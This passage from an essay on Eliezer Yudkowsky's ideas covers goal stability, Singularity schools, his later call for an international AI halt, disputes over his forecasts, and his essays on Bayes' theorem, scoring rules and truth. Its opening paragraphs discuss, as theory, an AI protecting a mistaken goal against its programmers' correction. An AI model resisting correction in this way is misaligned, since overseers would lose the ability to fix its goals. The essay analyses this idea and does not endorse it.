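
The argument assumes that the mind can foresee the effects of a change and has fairly definite goals about the state of the world. People often wish they had different desires, as addicts do, and a mind with conflicting goals might edit some of them to suit the others. The argument also assumes that the mind itself decides whether to change. When a system is retrained, the developer decides, so the argument doesn't show that goals survive training. Outside rewards can also reverse the decision. If someone credibly offered to spare a thousand lives if Gandhi took the pill, he might take it because of his present goals.

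This argument is also in tension with the hope in *Creating Friendly AI* that an AI would correct its programmers' philosophical mistakes. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have the same reason to protect that goal as Gandhi has to protect his. Designers would have to make openness to correction part of the original goal before the system could resist.

### Three theories under one name

By 2007, people were using the word "Singularity" for several different predictions. In "Three Major Singularity Schools", first published that year on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky separates them and gives each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

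| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than people expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future | Vernor Vinge |
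| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | The process runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, explained the first idea through evolution, which he described in Edge's *The Singularity* as an accelerating process whose powers grow exponentially. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

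Yudkowsky thinks the core claims are compatible but the strong ones tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 is predicting a future that the event-horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take over the research.

Yudkowsky had once mixed the schools himself, drawing on all three in and around "Staring into the Singularity". The distinction also matters for his later work, because trying to choose a superintelligence's goals would be pointless if nothing about it were predictable. A person who cannot name a chess computer's next move can still predict that it will win, and the Gandhi argument is a prediction of the same general kind.

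### His position since 2025

Yudkowsky no longer wants superintelligence as soon as possible, no longer expects morality to follow from intelligence, and no longer thinks a best guess is reason enough to build. He still believes in the intelligence explosion and still thinks humanity's future depends on the first superintelligence. But his warnings rely less on self-rewriting code than they once did. He now thinks ordinary improvements by human developers may produce a dangerous leap before an AI starts to redesign itself.

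In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. Developers train modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this produces useful behaviour but doesn't let developers control what the system ends up pursuing. They want an international agreement to stop the work and monitor the advanced chips that large-scale training requires. They suggest that monitoring could apply to as few as eight of the most powerful chips of 2024.

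This is his most complete reversal on policy. In 1999 he planned to evade regulation, in 2001 he rated it negatively, and in 2006 he thought a worldwide halt hopeless. It also answers Legg, since a ban would make the rivals wait too. Critics doubt that states would agree to it. The nuclear powers limited arsenals they had already built, but under this treaty governments would give up a technology before they had it. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. Supporters answer that large computing centres are hard to hide from foreign intelligence services.

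### The dispute over his forecasts

By the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky was writing as if extinction through AI were almost certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence, and acknowledged that they were cherry-picked. The original texts support some of these examples better than others.

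**Nanotechnology.** Garfinkel quotes an essay, last updated in 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to destroy humanity by default. Yudkowsky is less definite about the date in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he gives a 95 per cent chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015. He first put the midpoint at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier. Even the widest range was too early. He also predicts there that the world will end in nanotechnological war without intervention, so Garfinkel's summary is fair.

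In 2001, Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected their final-stage AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel leaves out the next sentence, which calls this only a guess that depends heavily on funding. In January 2002, Yudkowsky gave the same outer range but considered 2008 to 2015 more likely. In September 1999, he had given 2020 as the date for AI if he was "not running things", and hoped for 2005 himself. The early dates therefore reflect confidence in his own project more than a general belief that AI was close.

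This supports Garfinkel's further charge that Yudkowsky overrated his technical insights. In its 2001 documentation for the programming language Flare, the institute promised to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. A later recruiting text, which Garfinkel dates to 2005 at the latest, describes a new theory of AI that might allow a few brilliant people to do the job. Yudkowsky had stopped short of writing code in 2002, but he still planned to build AI.

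Garfinkel cites Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement, with new insights and little computing power, building an AI that would rewrite itself and soon overtake the world. Garfinkel dates this to 2008, but the page he cites in the collected debate comes from a live exchange in 2011. The later date helps Garfinkel's case, because Yudkowsky was 31 by then. Garfinkel also says that Yudkowsky entertained a rise in economic output of twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This claim is weaker, because in the passage Garfinkel reproduces in a note, Yudkowsky says the figure "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, after the AI has nanotechnology.

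The leading AI systems have since come from organisations with huge amounts of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's side better and counts against the idea that a small team could build one in a basement. This doesn't settle whether a later system could improve abruptly, and some of Yudkowsky's defenders still expect one to. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand.

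**The strength of his arguments.** Two of the examples concern reasoning, not dates. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's case in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify the roughly 50 per cent chance of doom that Yudkowsky later recalled giving, and that it relied on a very fast takeoff. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, however, Yudkowsky's premise was that AIs might gain ability very rapidly, or end up far more capable than people, or some mixture of the two. Garfinkel also criticises an argument based on a theorem in decision theory, which states that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises expected utility. He doubts that much follows from this about how real AI systems will behave.

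**Failure to acknowledge the record.** Garfinkel grants that Yudkowsky disowned his early work, but notes that the retractions concern the neglect of AI safety, not the failed forecasts. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* supports this, since it is about the danger of the 1997 designs and not the date of nanotechnology. But Yudkowsky had brought up his forecasts for both technologies in a dialogue published before the dispute. He excused his younger self there by saying that in 1999 "almost nobody is putting probability distributions on things". *The Plan to Singularity* contains such a distribution for nanotechnology, and recommends expressing beliefs as curves and probabilities.

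Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had been about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, that quoting it was like digging up a school essay, and that a person who visibly learns from mistakes deserves more trust. Garfinkel answered that few people start an organisation and spend years working on what they wrote at school. He added that a retraction leaves the failed prediction on the record, and that he could find no text in which Yudkowsky drew lessons from it for his forecasts about AI.

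The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended Yudkowsky on other grounds. He argued that Yudkowsky had helped to open up a new and difficult subject, where a mixed record is "the price of entry", and that many people with cleaner records had made no large claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and then take his whole view of the problem seriously.

In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives the result 30 per cent of the weight arrives at 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 per cent. That is twice the figure of a reader who ignores him, and Ngo considered a factor of two small in decisions about funding. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought other decisions were far more sensitive. Preventing extinction by a pandemic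 matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the risk from AI is below one half. Ngo's correction removes most of that gap, but it requires readers to know how overconfident Yudkowsky is, which the two sides disputed.

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either supported his central claim about deference better or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining that he had picked the examples that came to mind first, after reading old papers and mailing lists. In hindsight, he would have qualified or dropped the decision theory example. He still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

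## 2003 to 2008: the essays on probability, truth and reasoning

Yudkowsky dates the start of his training as a rationalist to his change of mind about AI in late 2002. His first long essay on reasoning followed in 2003, and the others are dated 2005 to 2008. The most specialised, *(The Cartoon Guide to) Lob's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2008), gives an illustrated proof of a result about formal systems of arithmetic: whenever such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can also prove the statement itself. The other essays are for general readers and require little mathematics beyond multiplication and division.

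### The Bayes essay

Yudkowsky builds *Bayes' Theorem* around a medical problem. One per cent of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80 per cent of the women who have cancer and for 9.6 per cent of those who do not. The reader has to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

He answers by counting. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the about 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, which is 7.8 per cent. People who answer 80 per cent have confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result.

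The 1 per cent is the prior probability, which applies before the test, and the 7.8 per cent is the posterior probability, which applies after it. If C stands for cancer, H for no cancer and T for a positive test, the theorem reads:

P(C|T) = P(C) × P(T|C) / P(T)

The vertical bar means "given". The product P(C) × P(T|C) corresponds to the 80 women who have cancer and test positive. P(T) corresponds to all 1,030 positive results, including false alarms: P(T) = P(C) × P(T|C) + P(H) × P(T|H).

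The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is 80/9.6, or 8.33, times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by it gives 8.33 to 99, which is again 7.8 per cent. A second positive result would raise the figure to about 41 per cent, but only if the two tests had independent errors. If some harmless feature of the tissue caused the first false alarm, it might well cause another.

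Yudkowsky varies the test to show that a high detection rate is not enough. If the mammogram came back positive for 80 per cent of women in both groups, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a positive result would leave the probability of cancer at 1 per cent. If it still detected 80 per cent of cancers but gave a false alarm for only one healthy woman in a million, a positive result would raise the probability to 99.988 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a positive result doesn't show how many cancers a test misses. In *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, an abridged reprint, he compares the mammogram with a test that detects 8 per cent of cancers and gives 0.96 per cent false alarms. Both have a ratio of 8.33, but the second test misses 92 per cent of cancers.

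The odds form is central to the newer guide on Arbital. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses an invented disease with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a test that is positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance that a patient who tests positive is sick. He compares the patients to red and blue water flowing down a waterfall. The mixture at the bottom depends on the ratio of red to blue at the top and on the share of each that gets through, but not on the total amount of water.

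Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide offers different routes for different readers, including a twelve-page route that covers every form of the rule and its use in science. Arbital's developers discontinued the site in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team later worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong.

### The figures on doctors

Yudkowsky writes that only about 15 per cent of doctors solve the mammogram problem, that most put the answer between 70 and 80 per cent, and that 46 per cent get it right if the problem gives counts of women. The claim about answers between 70 and 80 per cent comes from David Eddy, who reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians answered in that range, according to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995).

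The other two figures closely match the results of that 1995 study, in which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that 16 per cent of answers were correct when participants were given probabilities and 46 per cent when they were given counts. But the participants were students at the University of Salzburg, and the figures are averages over fifteen problems. *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999) reports a later experiment with 48 doctors. Two of the 24 doctors given probabilities (8 per cent) solved the mammogram problem, compared with eleven of the 24 given counts (46 per cent). Yudkowsky's 46 per cent is therefore correct for doctors, but his 15 per cent is nearly double the actual result.

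The counts that help are those Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call natural frequencies, which someone would get by observing patients one after another. If 8 of 10 women with cancer test positive, and so do 95 of 990 women without it, the reader only has to divide 8 by 103, because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is. Yudkowsky also gives a version with "800 out of 1000 women with breast cancer", and writes that doctors do somewhat better with it. But wording of this kind leaves out how rare the disease is, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage report that people do as badly with it as with probabilities.

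Later research confirms that natural frequencies help, but finds lower scores than earlier studies did. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that 24 per cent of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4 per cent with probabilities.

The mistake has practical consequences. In another of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's studies, an AIDS counsellor told a low-risk client that a positive test would mean a 99.9 per cent chance of infection. On the counsellor's own figures, about one in 1,000 men like the client was infected and would test positive, and about one of the 999 uninfected men would also test positive. A positive test therefore meant about a one in two chance of infection.

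The figure of 15 per cent has spread with the essay. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, repeated it as fact in *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*, a post on his blog Coding Horror, where he called the essay "an extraordinary piece". A University of Colorado web server holds a copy of Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, and in *Back to Basics* (2018), a blogger recalls instinctively reaching for the essay when a friend wanted an introduction to Bayesian statistics. In a survey of the newer guide's readers, summarised in Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn*, 45 per cent said they would definitely send the guide to a friend and another 45 per cent said they probably would. The survey was voluntary and came at the end of the guide, so it missed readers who gave up halfway. None of this measures how many people read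 the essays, or whether they reasoned better afterwards.

### Where the numbers come from

Yudkowsky argues that Bayes' theorem has its form because P(T|C), the probability of a positive test given cancer, describes how the test works physically. The mammogram would still detect 80 per cent of cancers in a group where 10 per cent of women had the disease, so one could put the new prior into the formula and get a 48 per cent chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. He adds that one should check that the detection rate holds before relying on it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, answering other psychologists who had made the same argument, give two reasons to doubt that it does. Mammograms detect a smaller share of cancers in younger women, who also have lower rates of the disease. And someone has to decide how suspicious an image must look to count as positive, and that decision depends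 partly on how common the disease is.

Priors pose a more general difficulty. Yudkowsky jokingly answers the question of where they originally come from with "Never ask that question." His serious answer is that priors can be right or wrong like any other belief, and that a population study can establish how common breast cancer is. This method works for diseases but not for scientific theories, because nobody can survey a population of universes and count those in which a theory holds. Many statisticians have avoided priors for this reason.

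In "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" (2005), Yudkowsky replies that ignoring priors is worse. Suppose ten coin flips produce an ordinary-looking sequence of heads and tails. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to produce exactly that sequence fits the result about a thousand times better than the hypothesis of a fair coin. Anyone who looked only at fit would always conclude that the coin was fixed. But if the prior probability of a fixed coin was 1 per cent, that 1 per cent is divided among all 1,024 possible sequences, so the particular hypothesis starts at about one in 100,000 and rises to only about 1 per cent after the flips. The example shows that people need priors, but not how to agree on them.

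It is also unclear how often people need to do the arithmetic. *Bayes' rule*, the newer guide's quick introduction, quotes Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner on "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Many of them know the theorem but rarely calculate with it. Tetlock and Gardner say that revising beliefs repeatedly and in proportion to the evidence matters more.

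### How to score a prediction

"A Technical Explanation" begins with a teacher who asks physics students to touch a metal plate beside a radiator. The near side is cool and the far side is warm. The students suggest air currents or strange metals, but she had turned the plate round. They could have explained any pattern of temperatures this way, so their explanations were worthless. To make this point precise, Yudkowsky needs a way to measure how well someone predicted an outcome.

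He compares probability to a fixed lump of clay. A forecaster has to divide it between the colours of a light that can flash red, blue or green, and can put more on blue only by taking some from the others. Suppose the forecaster divides a dollar between the colours and receives whatever he bet on the one that flashes. If red comes up six times in ten and the others twice each, bets of 60, 20 and 20 cents earn 44 cents a round on average. Betting the whole dollar on red earns an average of 60 cents, so this payoff rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

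Under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by stating their true probabilities. Yudkowsky also requires that the score be the same whether one counts two flashes as two predictions or as one. Suppose a forecaster gives green 60 per cent on the first flash and, if it is green, gives blue 25 per cent on the second. The probability of green followed by blue is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 per cent, so the score for 15 per cent must equal the sum of the scores for 60 and 25 per cent. Logarithms have this property because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, the scores for 60 and 25 per cent are −0.74 and −2 bits, and the score for 15 per cent is −2.74 bits.

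Yudkowsky concludes that the logarithm is "the only possible scoring rule". This requires a further condition, for example that a higher probability for the actual outcome never lowers the score, to rule out wildly irregular functions that also turn multiplication into addition. The rule is then unique except for a positive constant factor, which amounts to the choice of base that he leaves open.

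He also mentions the squared-error rule, which pays one dollar minus the square of the difference between one dollar and the bet on the winning colour. As he words it, the rule is proper for two colours but not for three. If red, blue and green come up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, the best bets are about 61, 35 and 3 cents. The standard version also counts the errors on the losing colours and is proper for any number of outcomes, but its scores don't add up across rounds in the way he requires.

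The two rules differ most in how they penalize false certainty. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Yudkowsky welcomes this, and invents a mock religion whose one mortal sin is assigning a probability of 1 to anything. Someone who doesn't want one mistake to outweigh a hundred good forecasts could reasonably prefer the squared-error rule, which limits the penalty for each forecast.

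People are well calibrated if the events they give a 90 per cent chance happen 90 per cent of the time, but a good score takes more than good calibration. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by saying "50 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but gives the full set of correct answers a probability of only 0.1 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure each time and gets two wrong is overconfident, but gives the full set a probability of 0.4 per cent and scores better.

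The rule also applies to Yudkowsky's own forecasts. His 95 per cent range for the arrival of nanotechnology, 2002 to 2020, left at most 5 per cent for any later date. Nanotechnology had not arrived by 2020, so the forecast scores −4.3 bits at best, where even odds would have scored −1. A single miss doesn't prove poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster also misses one in twenty such forecasts.

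### Precise theories and vague ones

Yudkowsky then applies the clay analogy to theories. An experiment produces a whole number from 0 to 99, and the result is 51. One theory gives 51 a probability of 90 per cent. Another gives 90 per cent to the fifties as a whole, or 9 per cent to each number in that range. A third treats all hundred numbers as equally likely. He starts with prior odds of 1 to 10 to 200, because there are a hundred theories of the first kind, ten of the second and one of the third. The table compares only these three theories.

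| Theory | Probability it gives to 51 | Prior | After one 51 | After a second 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually exactly 51 | 90% | 0.5% | 24% | 89% |
| Usually in the fifties | 9% | 4.7% | 24% | 9% |
| Any number from 0 to 99 | 1% | 94.8% | 53% | 2% |

The precise theory wins because its prediction could more easily have been wrong. If the results had been 52, 51 and 58, the vaguer theory, which predicts a number from 50 to 59, would have won. The prior probabilities depend on which theories are considered. Yudkowsky includes the range 50 to 59 but not 49 to 58, and notes that this choice needs a reason. In real science, people may disagree about which theories to include.

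The limit on clay also means that opposite observations cannot both support the same theory. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and wrote in 1631 that the courts took both fear and calm as proof of guilt. *Bayes' rule* gives a modern example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942, the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. But an absence of sabotage is more likely without a conspiracy than with one, so the likelihood ratio is below 1 whatever the exact numbers, and the observation should have reduced his suspicion.

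Scientists write down their predictions in advance to guard against the temptation to adjust them afterwards. Yudkowsky calls this a moral custom of science and not a theorem, because the probability a theory gives to an observation doesn't depend on when anyone works it out.

Yudkowsky treats the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute theories but never confirm them, as a special case of Bayes' theorem. If a theory gives an observation a probability of 0.0001 per cent and the alternatives give it 1 per cent, the observation counts 10,000 to 1 against the theory. A successful prediction usually counts for less, because other theories may predict the same thing, as Einstein's theory did where Newton's had succeeded. A follower of Popper would reject this interpretation, since Popper denied that evidence can make a theory probable. In practice, as Yudkowsky concedes,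 nobody can calculate what all the alternatives predict, because they include theories that nobody has thought of.

He admits that his standard for a "technical" theory is too strict. Nineteenth-century biologists had no numerical model of evolution, while physicists calculated that the Sun could have burned for at most 40 million years, which seemed too short for evolution. The biologists were right, and the physicists did not know about nuclear reactions. Rough predictions that keep coming true can therefore establish a theory.

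His most contentious target is the word "emergence". He thinks that calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" explains no more than calling it magic, because the phrase fits any behaviour. He does not object to a model that shows how an ant colony's behaviour arises from the behaviour of its ants. A defender of the word could answer that calling the colony's behaviour emergent does rule something out, because it denies that a queen directs the colony, and that denial could be false.

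### "The Simple Truth"

"The Simple Truth", which carries a copyright date of 2008, is a fable meant to restore what Yudkowsky calls a naive view of truth. His example is a seller of snake oil who, when told that a clinical study has refuted his claims, asks what "true" means. The essay is for people who cannot define the word but want to return to discussing whether the snake oil works.

A shepherd has to know each evening whether all his sheep are back in the fold. If he stops searching too early, wolves may kill a straggler. He begins to drop a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves and take one out whenever a sheep returns. When the bucket is empty, he can go to bed. Mark, a delegate from the Senate, comes to confiscate the magic pebbles. The shepherd's apprentice, Autrey, tells him that the magic lies in the level of pebbles, so Mark half-fills a bucket of his own and decides that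 everyone has a personal magic level. Later he suggests that the magic comes from several buckets matching, and that adding pebbles might create more sheep.

The shepherd replies that the sheep control the pebbles, not the other way around. He is building a cloth flap that releases a pebble when a passing sheep pushes it aside. In the same way, light from a person's shoelaces reaches their eyes and changes their beliefs about the shoelaces. The shepherd calls whatever determines his predictions "belief" and whatever determines his results "reality", and he needs both words because the results sometimes surprise him. Mark insists that people create their own realities. An inspector named Darwin suggests that Mark test this by stepping off a cliff, and Mark falls to his death.

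This is a correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a belief is true if the world is as the belief represents it. Yudkowsky adds a causal account of how beliefs come to match the world and explains why this matters.

Philosophers with other theories have answers that Mark never gives. A deflationist, who thinks that calling "snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white, could accept the bucket as an account of how people get reliable beliefs but deny that it explains what truth is. A pragmatist, who ties truth to what works in practice, could point out that the shepherd judges his bucket by whether he finds dead sheep in the morning. A coherentist, who thinks true beliefs are those that fit together in the best overall system, would include what people see in that system, and could add that the shepherd only ever checks the bucket against further observations. The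 shepherd can partly answer the coherentist by pointing out that the sheep were dead before he had any belief about them.

The causal story also leaves two gaps. If a goat pushed the cloth aside, a pebble would fall, so causation alone doesn't settle whether the pebbles stand for sheep or for any animal that size. The shepherd's purpose might settle it, but then representation depends on more than cause and effect. The second gap concerns numbers, which cause nothing. Yudkowsky's foreword treats "two plus two is four" as plainly true, but the fable doesn't explain how people come to know such truths.

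### "Twelve Virtues of Rationality"

"Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006) is written in short, solemn paragraphs modelled on a martial-arts manual, with no calculations. Four of the virtues concern willingness to change one's mind: curiosity, relinquishment of comfortable beliefs, lightness in following the evidence, and evenness between claims one likes and dislikes. Argument exposes beliefs to other people, and empiricism exposes them to observation. Yudkowsky values simplicity because each added detail is another way for a belief to be wrong, and precision because a guess of 40 to 50 is worth more than a guess of 1 to 100 if the answer is 42. Humility, perfectionism and scholarship concern improving as a thinker. By humility he means preparing for one's own errors, since confessing to them achieves nothing by itself.

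Evenness means holding welcome beliefs to as high a standard as unwelcome ones. Two years later, Yudkowsky found that he had not done this in his 1997 argument for building a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky takes the nameless twelfth virtue, the void, from the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who taught that every parry and strike must also be a movement to cut the enemy. Yudkowsky says every step of reasoning must likewise aim at the correct answer, and that following the rules does not excuse a wrong one. The other eleven virtues are therefore only means to that end. In his example, someone who believes that rationality means trusting a great teacher should still look at the sky if the teacher says it is green. He also allows that "Bayesian decision theory", his own favourite method, may be a wrong description of the goal.

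Taken literally, the rule is unfair to good reasoners who are unlucky. A doctor who gives a patient a 7.8 per cent chance of cancer has not made a mistake if the patient turns out to have it. The scoring rule in "A Technical Explanation" is fairer, because it scores forecasters on the probabilities they gave over many cases. But someone who has made only one important decision has no such record, and can be judged only on how they reasoned.
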